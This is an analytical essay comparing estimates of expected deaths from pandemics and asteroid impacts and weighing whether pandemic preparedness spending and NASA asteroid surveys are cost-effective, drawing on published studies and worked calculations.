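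Fan and colleagues based their estimate on past influenza pandemics and an insurance model that put the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.5% to 1%. They estimated 0.93 expected deaths a year per 10,000 people from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones, so severe pandemics account for about 95% of the 720,000 expected deaths a year. They considered their assumptions conservative. For example, they used a toll of at least 20 million for 1918, but India alone lost 14 million people with 18% of the world's population, which suggests that deaths elsewhere went uncounted.

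Madhav and colleagues instead simulated how new viruses would pass from animals to people and spread through travel, and how governments would respond. They also corrected for deaths that countries fail to report. Half of their simulated outbreaks kill about 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths. The average toll therefore depends mostly on events larger than any pandemic since 1918, and nobody knows how people would behave in one. They mention that mass quarantine could make the outcome better than their model predicts, and that social collapse could make it far worse.

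They gave no margin of error for the 2.5 million because the one they could calculate would have looked misleadingly narrow. An earlier estimate gives a better idea of the uncertainty. In 2021, Oppenheim, Madhav, Jamison and others used similar simulations and expected 3.7 million deaths from pandemic influenza and coronaviruses over a decade, or 370,000 a year, according to a table from the Center for Global Development. The later figure is almost seven times as high. Part of the data and code behind it is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun the model to find out why.

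The 2.5 million figure also looks high compared with the work of Marani and colleagues. The two groups roughly agree on how often to expect a pandemic like COVID-19. Madhav and colleagues expect one with at least as many deaths every 33 to 50 years, and Marani and colleagues expect one of similar intensity every 59 years. But Madhav and colleagues expect a pandemic that kills 46 million people every 50 to 100 years, while Marani and colleagues expect an epidemic as intense as the one in 1918 only every 400 years. The comparison is loose, because one group counts total deaths and the other counts deaths per year. Still, most of the disagreement is about the largest pandemics, which have the fewest past cases to study.

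A simpler method has the same problem. In *The costs and benefits of primary prevention of zoonotic pandemics*, Bernstein, Ando and colleagues (2022) averaged deaths since 1918 from viruses that came from animals and got 3.3 million a year. Bell and colleagues object that the 1918 influenza alone raises this figure almost tenfold. An average starting in 1920 would be much lower.

### Using estimates that differ severalfold

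The four direct estimates range from 370,000 to 3.3 million deaths a year, a ninefold difference. The tolls of malaria, tuberculosis and road crashes all fall within that range, so it is impossible to tell whether pandemics kill more or fewer people than each of these. But even the lowest estimate is ten times the earthquake toll in the National Research Council's table. Pandemics are therefore among the large causes of death by the Council's standard, which is accuracy to within a factor of ten.

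The estimates agree to within a factor of ten, but they are not independent, which weakens that agreement as evidence. All of them rely on the 1918 influenza, and Jamison worked on three of the four. Still, using them is better than leaving pandemics out. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, a widely used set of health forecasts, does not include new pandemics, though it cites the 2–3% yearly chance of one at least as bad as COVID-19. A planner who relied on those forecasts alone would in effect be estimating the toll of new pandemics at zero.

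A funder can make many decisions without knowing which estimate is right. The table shows the most a funder could pay for a programme that cuts expected pandemic deaths by 1% and still match the cost-effectiveness of charities that avert a death for $5,000.

| Estimate | Expected annual deaths | Deaths averted by a 1% cut | Most a funder could pay per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Global Development table, 2021 | 370,000 | 3,700 | $18.5 million |
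| Fan and colleagues | 720,000 | 7,200 | $36 million |
| Madhav and colleagues | 2.5 million | 25,000 | $125 million |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 3.3 million | 33,000 | $165 million |

A programme that costs $15 million a year is worth funding on every estimate of the average toll, and one that costs $200 million a year is not worth funding on any of them. The dispute about the toll changes the answer only for programmes with costs in between. The assumed 1% cut could easily be further from the truth than any of these toll estimates.

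The table leaves out engineered pandemics, for which there is no historical record. Madhav and colleagues excluded laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, which is one reason they call their figure a lower bound. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses tournament forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, put the chance at 0.85%, and experts in the field put it at 4%. If such a pandemic killed 800 million people and the risk were spread evenly over the rest of the century, it would add about 90,000 expected deaths a year using the superforecasters' estimate and 410,000 using the experts'. These forecasts are opinions and differ by almost a factor of five, but either would add substantially to the lowest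 estimate in the table.

### What would narrow the range

Better historical records would improve estimates for ordinary epidemics. Corral wants historians and epidemiologists to compile a proper record that includes the many medium-sized outbreaks missing from existing lists. *Trends of infectious diseases, epidemic patterns, and the association with meteorological events* covers 2,500 years and grades 1,776 records on three levels of severity. These grades can help locate missing epidemics, but researchers need death tolls to fit the tail of the distribution. Corral also suggests recording weekly deaths, since an epidemic's final toll reveals little about how it grew or what stopped it.

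More recent data could settle other questions sooner. If health agencies tested for new infections in the same way every year, they could tell a real rise in outbreaks from a rise in detection and judge whether the tripled rate is realistic. Researchers could also measure how much vaccines and treatments have reduced deaths since 1945, which would show how far the older severity figures still apply. If Madhav and colleagues released their full model, others could see which assumptions raised the estimate almost sevenfold in two years.

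The probability of the very deadliest epidemics will stay uncertain whatever historians find. The Black Death killed about a third of the people then alive, and no known epidemic has killed a larger share. Whether a disease could kill half of humanity, or nearly all of it, depends on biology and on how societies respond. We can learn only a little about either from a longer list of past epidemics.

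## Whether preparedness money saves lives: pandemics before and after 2020

A funder who knew the exact average toll of pandemics would still not know how many of those deaths money can prevent. COVID-19 is the best test so far, because four years before it began, experts had told governments what to buy and roughly what it would cost.

### What a commission asked for in 2016

After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, an international commission proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year, or about 65 cents per person worldwide, on defences against pandemics. The plan appeared in the National Academy of Medicine's *The Neglected Dimension of Global Security* (2016). Up to $3.4 billion would improve countries' own preparedness, $1 billion would pay for research on vaccines, drugs and equipment, and about $150 million would go to WHO and an emergency fund at the World Bank.

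The commission compared this with expected losses of more than $60 billion a year. That figure comes from El Turabi and Saynisch (2016), in *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics*. There were three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century, so they assumed a 3% chance of one each year. Those three had cost an estimated 0.7%, 3.1% and 4.8% of world output, an average of 2.87%, and world output was $74 trillion. This gives

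expected yearly loss = 0.03 × 0.0287 × $74 trillion ≈ $64 billion

They also simulated 10,000 centuries, and in a tenth of them the average loss was above $120 billion a year. The World Bank's estimate was $30 billion.

The plan would pay for itself if it prevented 7% of a $64 billion loss, or 15% of a $30 billion one. But the commission did not estimate how much of the loss the plan would prevent, the same gap that Parson found in Posner's formula. Instead, it argued that spending too little could lead to disaster, while spending too much would do little harm because better clinics and laboratories would help against tuberculosis and malaria even if no pandemic came. This is a good argument for clinics, but a weaker one for a vaccine against a disease that never appears, and a funder who mainly wants to reduce malaria can buy bed nets instead.

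### What donors spent

In 2019, poorer countries received $374 million in aid for pandemic preparedness, according to *Investing in Pandemic Preparedness*, from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington. This was less than 1% of that year's $41 billion in health aid, which shows how low a priority preparedness was for donors. The figure is not directly comparable with the commission's $4.5 billion, which included research and countries' own spending.

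IHME has since published new estimates, so figures from different editions may not match. A 2023 IHME release implies that donors gave about $4.2 billion for preparedness from 2000 to 2019, an average of $210 million a year. IHME staff writing in Think Global Health, which the institute runs with the Council on Foreign Relations, put the total for 1990 to 2021 at $6.5 billion, less than 1 percent of health aid.

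Donors then gave $37.8 billion for COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, about 100 times what they gave for preparedness in 2019. The pandemic killed more than 18 million people over those two years, according to an IHME estimate in Think Global Health, though countries reported fewer than 6 million deaths. At its 2024 rate, malaria would take about 30 years to kill 18 million people.

Donors did not distribute the emergency money in close proportion to deaths. IHME found that sub-Saharan Africa received 34% of the money and had 13.5% of the COVID-19 deaths, while South Asia received 15% and had 27% of the deaths in low- and middle-income countries. Aid should go where it prevents the most deaths, which may not be where the most people die, but a gap this wide suggests that donors used neither criterion.

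### Why relief is more popular than prevention

Preparedness aid had also jumped after the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola epidemic. The World Bank called this pattern "panic and neglect", and elections may help explain it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that US voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for disaster preparedness.

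"Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy" combined the results of five US presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004, with records of disaster damage and federal spending in 3,141 counties. It compared each county with itself over time, so that the county's usual politics or weather would not distort the result, and adjusted for national swings. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in that county, or one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, a ratio of about 16 to 1.

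Preparedness prevented more damage than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra 1% of preparedness spending, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in an election cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for each dollar spent. After including the damage prevented in later cycles and allowing for interest and depreciation, they put the full benefit at about $15 per dollar. The standard error on their main estimate implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The $15 is an average, and they expected the next dollar to achieve less if the government had already paid for the most urgent projects.

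Short memories don't seem to explain why voters ignored preparedness spending, though they have been called myopic for it. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect on their votes as relief over three years. Voters rewarded payments made directly to people, such as farmers who had lost crops, but ignored collective relief such as clearing debris. Since only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, voters may have been ignoring shared benefits in general rather than prevention in particular.

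The benefits of pandemic preparedness are also shared, and much of the benefit goes to people in other countries who cannot vote in the donor's elections. Preparedness probably appeals to voters even less than flood defences, which people can see working every few years.

### Whether prepared countries lost fewer people

The Global Health Security Index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. In 2019 the United States ranked first and the United Kingdom second. Two years later the United States had the world's highest death toll, more than 700,000, as Patel and Sridhar pointed out in *Toward better pandemic preparedness* (2021). The British toll was seven times the 20,000 that the government's chief scientific adviser had said would be a "good outcome". New Zealand, which kept the virus out for much of the first two years, had scored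 54, compared with 83.5 for the United States, according to *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*.

Comparing total deaths is unfair to a large country, but studies of many countries found similar results. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the Global Health Security Index (GHSI) concluded that it had failed, and several found more deaths in countries with higher scores.

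These early tests had two serious problems. Countries with high scores tend to be better at diagnosing and recording deaths, and they have more old people, who are much more likely to die of COVID-19. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. Instead of reported deaths, they used IHME's estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. To adjust for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate.

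The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment, meaning better-prepared countries tended to do slightly worse, and −0.39 after it, meaning they tended to do better. (A correlation of −1 would mean that deaths fell in perfect step with rising scores, and 0 would mean no such link.) Among countries with similar income per head, a score five points higher was associated with a death ratio 0.21 lower, a difference of about 12% of the world average.

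This result is encouraging, but it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Several of the researchers work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the US non-profit that helps produce the index. Critics also objected to how the analysis handled national income, and the researchers responded in *Authors' reply to 'assessments of the performance of pandemic preparedness measures'* (2024). Infection data provide some support. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for incomplete data and found that a 10% higher score was associated with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days, whereas reported cases had shown no clear link.

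The separate parts of the index are more informative than the total. The table gives some of the correlations with age-adjusted excess deaths that Ledesma and colleagues found.

| Part of the index | Correlation with deaths |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Capacity of clinics, hospitals and care centres | −0.41 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| National emergency plan | −0.23 |
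| Laboratory strength and quality | −0.14 |
| Real-time surveillance and reporting | −0.12 |
| Capacity to test and approve new treatments and vaccines | −0.10 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

The correlations for the last four factors are too weak to distinguish from chance, and those factors are among the things that preparedness budgets usually buy. The strongest correlation is with how well a government works in general, which is much harder for a donor to fund than a laboratory.

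Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, compared 177 countries up to September 2021. Summarising such comparisons in Think Global Health, IHME staff wrote that standard measures of preparedness had no meaningful link with outcomes, while trust in government was more closely tied to infections and vaccine uptake. Trust may partly cause these differences, since people who trust a health ministry are more likely to follow its advice, but it may also just be higher where governments are competent.

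None of this proves that laboratories and emergency plans are useless. *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?* argues that predicting deaths is the wrong test for these scores. Comparing many different countries at one point in time is a poor way to measure what any one programme achieved, and a good plan saves nobody if the country's leaders ignore it. But anyone seeking billions of dollars for general preparedness needs better evidence than a correlation that depends on which death estimates the analyst uses.

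### Vaccines as a separate purchase

One successful vaccine can protect people everywhere, so the case for vaccine research does not depend on how well each country is governed. Chinese scientists published the new coronavirus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first messenger-RNA vaccine that December. Messenger RNA is a vaccine platform, a method that developers can adapt to a new virus by changing the genetic sequence. They could move quickly because researchers had already spent years on the method. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international partnership that funds vaccine development, now aims to have new vaccines ready within 100 days of an outbreak.

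IHME estimates that an average of 750,000 people a month died in the first two years of the pandemic, so a few months could matter a great deal. How much a funder should pay for those months depends on what it counts as an acceptable cost per life saved. Suppose a pandemic that kills 18 million people has a 3% chance of happening each year. Spending $1 billion a year then costs about $33 billion per pandemic. The table shows how many lives the spending would have to save in each pandemic. The middle column uses $1.3 million per life, a worldwide value from a 2023 study by the economist Rachel Glennerster and colleagues. The last column uses $5,000, which is what it costs the best charities to avert a death.

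| Yearly spending | Lives per pandemic to pass at $1.3 million each | Lives per pandemic to match the best charities |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (the commission's research budget) | 26,000 | 6.7 million |
| $4.5 billion (the whole plan) | 115,000 | 30 million |

The research budget passes the cost-benefit test if it prevents about one death in 700. To match the charities, it would have to prevent more than a third of the deaths, and the whole plan could not match them even if it prevented every death. The calculation leaves out economic losses, smaller outbreaks and pandemics much worse than COVID-19, and including them would strengthen the case for preparedness. Even so, a government could sensibly fund the whole plan while a donor who wanted only to prevent deaths chose bed nets, or perhaps paid for a few neglected vaccine projects.

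### The REPPARE critique

REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, thinks the official case for preparedness is badly inflated. Its members include David Bell and Jean von Agris, who also question whether new diseases are emerging more often. The group is funded by the Brownstone Institute, a US organisation known for opposing COVID-19 lockdowns, so its claims need to be checked with some care, but several are sound.

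Epidemics killed an average of 19,000 people a year in the half-century before COVID-19, scaled to today's population, according to *Closing the Deal?* (von Agris, Brown and colleagues, 2026). That is about a thirtieth of malaria's yearly toll and a sixtieth of tuberculosis's. The paper responds to *Closing the Deal* (2025), a report by the G20 High Level Independent Panel, which advises the world's largest economies.

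The average of 19,000 deaths a year comes from a period without a very large pandemic, and such a record will understate a heavy-tailed risk. Including IHME's 18 million deaths and the two years they span raises the average to about 360,000, nineteen times as high. Malaria would still kill about twice as many people a year and tuberculosis about three times as many, down from thirty and sixty times. Von Agris and colleagues also attribute much of Madhav and colleagues' estimate to medieval plague, but that estimate covers only influenza and new coronaviruses.

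Von Agris and colleagues' criticism of the cost estimates is stronger. The panel cites Glennerster and colleagues' figure of more than $700 billion a year in expected losses from pandemics. They estimated the loss of output at 14.4% for COVID-19 and 6% for the far deadlier influenza of 1918. Von Agris and colleagues attribute the difference to lockdowns, which governments chose and might not choose again. They also object that the study gives every death the same value, although COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Counting years of life instead of deaths would reduce the estimated loss.

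Some of the economic damage, however, occurs even without government orders. SARS killed fewer than 800 people in 2003 but cost more than $40 billion, mainly because people were afraid of catching it. At the outbreak's peak, air traffic in Hong Kong fell by 80% and retail sales by half, according to the National Academy of Medicine. Von Agris and colleagues accept that the effects of the virus and of the lockdowns are hard to separate. Better preparation might also make governments less inclined to impose lockdowns, in which case the avoided cost would count as a benefit of preparedness spending.

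In its first report, in 2021, the panel had projected a return of 300 to 1 on preparedness spending. Von Agris and colleagues object that this assumes preparedness can prevent nearly all of a pandemic's economic cost. If it prevented only a hundredth as much, the return would be 3 to 1. The spending would still be worthwhile, but preparedness would no longer be an obvious first choice.

They are less convincing on vaccines. They note that the main trials of messenger-RNA vaccines did not show fewer deaths from all causes. But the trials followed mostly healthy adults for a few months and measured whether they fell ill with COVID-19. Too few people died in either group to show much about whether the vaccines reduced deaths.

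Critics mainly worry that preparedness takes money from fighting diseases that are killing people now. WHO and the World Bank have called for about $10.5 billion a year in preparedness aid. REPPARE's *The Cost of Pandemic Preparedness* compares this with the $1.1 billion in aid given for tuberculosis in 2022 and the $2.4 billion for malaria in 2021. The commission had responded to this worry in 2016 by arguing that much of the preparedness money would help against those diseases too. Whether it does depends on what the money buys. The World Bank's Pandemic Fund, which gives grants to poorer countries, pays only for surveillance, laboratories and the staff for both, and expects countries to contribute money of their own.

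So far the direct losses look small. Malaria aid was only 3.5% lower in 2020 and 2021 than in the previous two years, according to Think Global Health, even though donors also provided $37.8 billion for COVID-19. Most of the preparedness money that REPPARE warns about never arrived.

### Funding since the pandemic

The G20 High Level Independent Panel (2021) asked for at least $75 billion in extra international funding over five years, or $15 billion a year. Von Agris and colleagues report that the Pandemic Fund had awarded $885 million in grants by January 2026. That equals about three weeks of the funding the panel requested.

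Countries agreed on new rules more readily than on money. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Its central bargain was that countries would share samples of dangerous pathogens, and vaccine makers would in return sell part of their output to poorer countries at a discount. In January 2026 governments were still negotiating the details, so the agreement was not yet open for signature. By then the United States, WHO's largest funder, had left the organisation, and Argentina had announced that it would follow. Britain and other large donors were also cutting aid.

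The panel's 2025 report again called for $15 billion a year. It also wanted countries to spend 0.1% to 0.2% of national income on preparedness at home, and richer countries to put 0.5% to 1% of their defence and security budgets into biological security. Drawing on defence budgets would at least avoid competing directly with malaria programmes for money. It would also fit Healy and Malhotra's findings, since voters already accept paying for armies in peacetime.

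### Whether COVID-19 proved the forecasts right

A pandemic began within four years of the commission's warning, which might suggest that its assumed 3% yearly chance was right. The table compares that figure with a yearly chance of 1%.

| Yearly chance of a pandemic | Chance of at least one within four years | Chance of exactly one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% | 31% |
| 3% | 11.5% | 34% |

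One severe pandemic in 50 years is almost as likely if the annual chance is 1% as if it is 3%, so that record barely helps to choose between the two estimates. Over four years, a pandemic is almost three times as likely at 3% as at 1%, but the four years that ended in a pandemic are weak evidence for 3% because people single them out for that reason.

The commission also greatly underestimated the size of the loss. The average pandemic in El Turabi and Saynisch's model cost about $2.1 trillion, while the G20 panel puts the output lost to COVID-19 at $13.8 trillion by 2024. The gap is partly because the model covered only the first year and partly because nobody had expected lockdowns on that scale.

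Even if the commission was right about the danger, spending the $4.5 billion could still have saved few lives, for instance if most of it had gone to emergency operations centres in countries whose leaders then ignored them.

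## Asteroid surveys: a small risk that could be measured and reduced

Nobody knows how much pandemic risk an emergency operations centre removes. The results of an asteroid survey are much easier to measure, because astronomers can estimate how many dangerous asteroids exist, count the ones they have found, and work out whether any of those will hit Earth in the next century.

### From impact rates to expected deaths

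Analysts calculate expected annual deaths for each size of asteroid and add up the results:

expected annual deaths = impacts per year × deaths per impact × share of asteroids not yet found

NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003) estimated that an asteroid about 1.6 kilometres across hits Earth once in 3.3 million years. It assumed that such an impact would kill 10% of the 6 billion people then alive, or 600 million, an average of about 180 deaths a year. It projected that astronomers would have found three-quarters of the asteroids in this size range by 2008, which would leave about 45 deaths a year.

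Before allowing for any discoveries, the team estimated 1,011 deaths a year from impacts that would damage the climate worldwide and about 60 from blasts on land. Large asteroids account for most of the total because the death toll jumps once an impact is big enough to cause a global catastrophe. Below that threshold, expected deaths slowly decline as asteroids get bigger, because doubling the diameter makes an impact about five times rarer but the area of blast damage only four times larger. In the team's model, an asteroid 1.3 kilometres across kills 2.7 million people by blast, while one 1.6 kilometres across is above the threshold and kills 600 million. The larger impact is only about 40% rarer, so expected deaths rise more than a hundredfold.

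The table shows the same pattern in later figures. The impact intervals come from the National Research Council. The casualty numbers come from *Update to Determine the Feasibility of Enhancing the Search and Characterization* (2017), by a second NASA expert team, Stokes, Barbee and colleagues. The last column divides casualties by the impact interval in years, so it gives only a rough idea of how much each asteroid size matters.

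| Diameter | Average time between impacts | Average casualties per impact | Casualties per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 2,000 years | 400 | 0.2 |
| 140 metres | 30,000 years | 44,000 | 1.5 |
| 300 metres | 100,000 years | 197,000 | 2 |
| 600 metres | 200,000 years | 4.2 million | 21 |
| 1 kilometre | 700,000 years | 111 million | 160 |
| 5 kilometres | 30 million years | 3.2 billion | 105 |
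| 10 kilometres | 100 million years | 4.8 billion | 48 |

Asteroids the size of the one that probably killed the dinosaurs cause fewer expected casualties than those a tenth as wide, because the larger ones are much rarer and cannot kill more than the world's population. In the 2017 team's full calculation, asteroids between one and two kilometres across account for about 70% of expected casualties.

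Scientists know the frequency of impacts far better than the consequences. The two NASA teams estimated similar numbers of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre, about 1,100 and 934. But nobody has observed how the impact of a kilometre-wide asteroid affects a world that depends on farming. When the 2003 team raised or lowered the impact energy at which it assumed each death toll would occur by a factor of four, its estimate of 1,011 deaths changed to anywhere from 322 to 3,065. The National Research Council warned that there may not be a clear threshold, since the effects probably depend on where an asteroid lands and in what season.

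### How the estimate fell and then rose

In 1998 the US Congress set a goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years, an effort known as the Spaceguard Survey. By 2010 astronomers had found about 85% of them, and none of those had a significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century. According to the National Research Council, this cut the estimate of deaths from asteroid impacts from more than 1,000 a year to 91, the figure in its table of causes of death. By September 2011 NASA had counted 911 of an estimated 981 of these large asteroids. Alan Harris, whose model had produced the figure of 91, lowered his estimate to 64 deaths a year in 2012.

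Five years later, the second NASA team estimated that the asteroids still undiscovered in 2023 would cause about 180 casualties a year, nearly three times Harris's figure. The estimate was higher because the team's new model allowed for unusually dense or fast asteroids, so some smaller ones could also cause a global catastrophe. It raised the estimate for all asteroids, found and unfound, to about 2,500 casualties a year. Global effects account for 95% of the 180 casualties, even though few of the largest asteroids remain undiscovered.

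Surveys have done even more to reduce the risk of extinction. NASA believes astronomers have found every near-Earth asteroid at least ten kilometres across, which removes much of the risk Matheny used to estimate the value of asteroid defence. Comets from the outer solar system are harder to rule out because they arrive with only months or a few years of warning. The 2003 team estimated that comets account for about 10 deaths a year, roughly 1% of the original total. Comets make up a growing share of the remaining risk as astronomers find more asteroids.

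### What a survey can and cannot do

Finding an asteroid does not change its orbit, so the fall from more than 1,000 expected deaths a year to 91 did not save any lives. Astronomers learned that the large asteroids they found were already on orbits that would miss Earth for the next century. The National Research Council compared a survey to looking both ways before crossing a street, which helps a person decide when to cross but has no effect on the traffic.

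The survey was still worth paying for, because nobody knew this beforehand and it might have found an asteroid on course for Earth. Economists call this kind of benefit the value of information, meaning the expected gain from learning something that could change a decision. For a survey that has not yet started,

expected deaths averted = expected deaths from the asteroids it will find × chance that people can then prevent those deaths

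The estimated chance of an asteroid impact can change even when the actual danger does not, as happened with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and by mid-February 2025 they estimated a 3.1% chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032. Within about a week they had almost ruled out an impact. Each observation narrowed the range of positions the asteroid might occupy in 2032. While Earth was still within that range, it took up a growing share of it, so the estimated chance rose. The chance fell once the range no longer included Earth. Using the 2017 team's average of about 560 casualties for an asteroid this size, the peak chance amounted to about 17 expected casualties.

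If 2024 YR4 had been on course for Earth, people would have had almost eight years to deflect it or evacuate. A small asteroid may come with much less warning. In a simulation that the National Research Council cites, more than 10% of the asteroids over 50 metres that hit Earth within 50 years struck before anyone discovered them. Stokes and colleagues assumed that an evacuation needs at least six days' notice. But evacuation cannot protect the world from failed harvests, so preventing most of the remaining expected deaths would require deflection.

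NASA tested deflection in September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), which crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The impact shortened Dimorphos's twelve-hour orbit by about half an hour, which is good evidence that a collision can move an asteroid of that size. An asteroid 1.5 kilometres across would have about 800 times the mass at the same density, so the test is weaker evidence about deflecting the larger asteroids that account for most of the risk.

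Deflecting a heavier asteroid might require a nuclear explosion. In a 2006 study quoted by the US grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2013), NASA expected nuclear explosions near the surface to be 10 to 100 times more effective than the non-nuclear methods it analysed. NASA also warned that deflection campaigns might have to be 100 to 1,000 times more reliable than existing space missions. Governments might also have to start building spacecraft while an impact was still uncertain, because waiting for certainty could leave too little time.

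### Harris's calculation

In a 2012 talk, Harris asked whether reducing the risk further was worth the money. Open Philanthropy quoted the science writer Emily Lakdawalla's account of the talk. Another 16 years of surveys, costing about $1 billion in total, would find 90% of asteroids larger than 140 metres and lower expected deaths from 64 a year to 33. That works out to $62.5 million a year to avert 31 deaths a year, or about $2 million per death averted.

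This calculation counts the benefit only while the spending lasts. But a catalogue of orbits remains useful after the survey ends, and the NASA teams counted benefits over about a century. The table keeps the cost at $1 billion and varies how long the reduction lasts.

| Years of benefit | Deaths averted | Cost per death averted |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 496 | $2.0 million |
| 50 | 1,550 | $645,000 |
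| 100 | 3,100 | $323,000 |

The first row counts the full reduction from the first year, which is a generous assumption. If the reduction instead grew steadily over the 16 years, each death averted would cost about $4 million. Over a century, this gradual increase makes little difference, and the cost would be about $350,000. Discounting matters more, because at 3% a year each death averted would cost nearly $1 million even if the benefit lasted forever.

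All these figures are based on the assumption that deflection or evacuation always works and costs nothing. If it worked half the time, every cost in the table would double.

By US government standards, the survey still looks worth its cost. The 2017 team valued a statistical life at $10.4 million in the United States and $2.08 million worldwide, and even Harris's original figure is slightly below the worldwide value. But a government that counted only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's population, would pay about $50 million per death averted over 16 years, or $8 million over a century. At $10.4 million per life, it would accept the survey only if it counted deaths averted over the full century.

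A donor who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible would choose bed nets. The best charities avert a death for about $5,000, roughly 65 times less than the survey would cost per death averted if its benefit lasted a century. To match them, the benefit would have to last about 6,500 years, but asteroid orbits change enough over thousands of years to make the catalogue out of date. Harris himself thought the survey was expensive as insurance and valuable mainly for its science.

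### Why the first survey was such a bargain

The original Spaceguard Survey looks far more cost-effective by the same method. The US spent about $4 million a year on it for 12 years, or roughly $50 million, and expected deaths fell by more than 900 a year. If that reduction lasts a century, each death averted cost about $550. The true cost was somewhat higher, since the Air Force helped fund the most productive search programme. Even so, if deflection had only a one-in-ten chance of working, the survey would have been about as cost-effective as the best charities.

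Later surveys can reduce the risk by less because the first one found most of the large asteroids, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to see. Asteroids 140 metres across are much fainter, and thousands of them have not been found. This is why the cost per death averted can differ several hundredfold between two asteroid surveys.

### What NASA's two expert teams concluded

The 2003 team recommended a survey that would find 90% of potentially hazardous asteroids larger than 140 metres. They expected it to cost $236 million to $397 million and to reduce the remaining toll from about 300 casualties a year to under 30. They valued each statistical life at $1.6 million and found that the benefits exceeded the costs within the first year for nearly every system they examined.

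The figure of 300 overstates deaths, however. More than half of it consisted of people in the path of tsunamis, most of whom the team expected to escape but counted as a stand-in for damaged property. The planetary scientist Clark Chapman counted only a tenth of these people as deaths, which lowered the total to 155, according to Open Philanthropy. The team's case is weaker with the lower total but still holds, because a survey that eliminated 90% of those deaths would pay for itself within about two years.

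The 2017 team used more detailed models and found that tsunamis would cause only about 3 casualties a year. But the cost of a system that could reach the 140-metre goal had risen to between $750 million and $2 billion. The table compares two of the team's options with continuing the existing surveys.

| System | Lifetime cost | Benefit in first five years | Benefit per dollar | Risk from smaller impacts removed by 2043 |
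|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing surveys | – | $332 million | – | 64% |
| Two-metre telescope on the ground | $82 million | $1.46 billion | 17.7 | 68% |
| Half-metre infrared telescope in space | $766 million | $2.52 billion | 3.3 | 92% |

The ground telescope has the best ratio of benefits to costs but would not reach the goal within 25 years. The space telescope costs $684 million more and brings $1.07 billion more in benefits over five years, or about $1.60 for each extra dollar. That figure is a better guide to the choice than the ratio of 3.3, and it still favours the space telescope, especially since the benefits continue after the fifth year.

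Saved lives make up about half of these benefits. The team valued the 180 yearly casualties, together with injuries and property damage, at $757 million, of which the lives account for $374 million at $2.08 million each. Like the 2003 team, they assumed that somebody could deflect a dangerous asteroid if it was found early enough, and they left out the cost of deflecting it.

Their figures also imply a lower cost per death averted than Harris's, mainly because they thought the remaining large asteroids were more dangerous than he did. Reducing casualties from 180 a year to 80 for a century would avert 10,000, at $75,000 to $200,000 each. That is still at least 15 times what the best charities need to avert a death.

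People who give priority to preventing the worst outcomes have a stronger reason to pay for the survey. In the 2017 team's model, completing it barely changes the chance of an unexpected impact with at least 10,000 casualties, because most small asteroids remain undiscovered. But the chance of one with more than a million casualties is about one-hundredth of what it was before any surveys, and much of that improvement does not show up in an average.

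### Why asteroids won the money

US spending on the search rose from about $4 million a year in 2010 to about $20 million by 2013. For 2026, Congress appropriated $300 million for one project, NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope similar to the one in the table. Congress and the White House have since disagreed over NASA's budget for fiscal 2027.

The 2026 appropriation comes to about $1.7 million for each of the 180 casualties expected in a year. Donors gave poorer countries $374 million for pandemic preparedness in 2019, or about $1,000 for each death in the lowest estimate of the yearly pandemic toll. The comparison is crude, because the asteroid figure is for an expensive year of building a telescope and the pandemic figure leaves out what countries spend on themselves, but no reasonable adjustment would eliminate a more than thousandfold difference.

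One likely reason is that Congress could give NASA a finite, measurable target: finding 90% of asteroids larger than 140 metres. Astronomers can report their progress towards it every year, while a health ministry asking for money to prevent pandemics has no comparable measure of progress. NASA also had scientific reasons to want the telescopes, which cost little compared with the rest of its budget. The United States can also search the sky alone, whereas pandemic preparedness needs the cooperation of nearly 200 governments.

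Frightening events helped too. In February 2013 a meteor exploded over Russia and injured many people, on the same day that an asteroid 45 metres across passed close to Earth. The meteor killed nobody and revealed almost nothing about kilometre-wide asteroids, but it made the danger easy to imagine. Open Philanthropy noted that two Democrats on the House subcommittee on space then called for more spending and that the Republican committee chairman announced a hearing.

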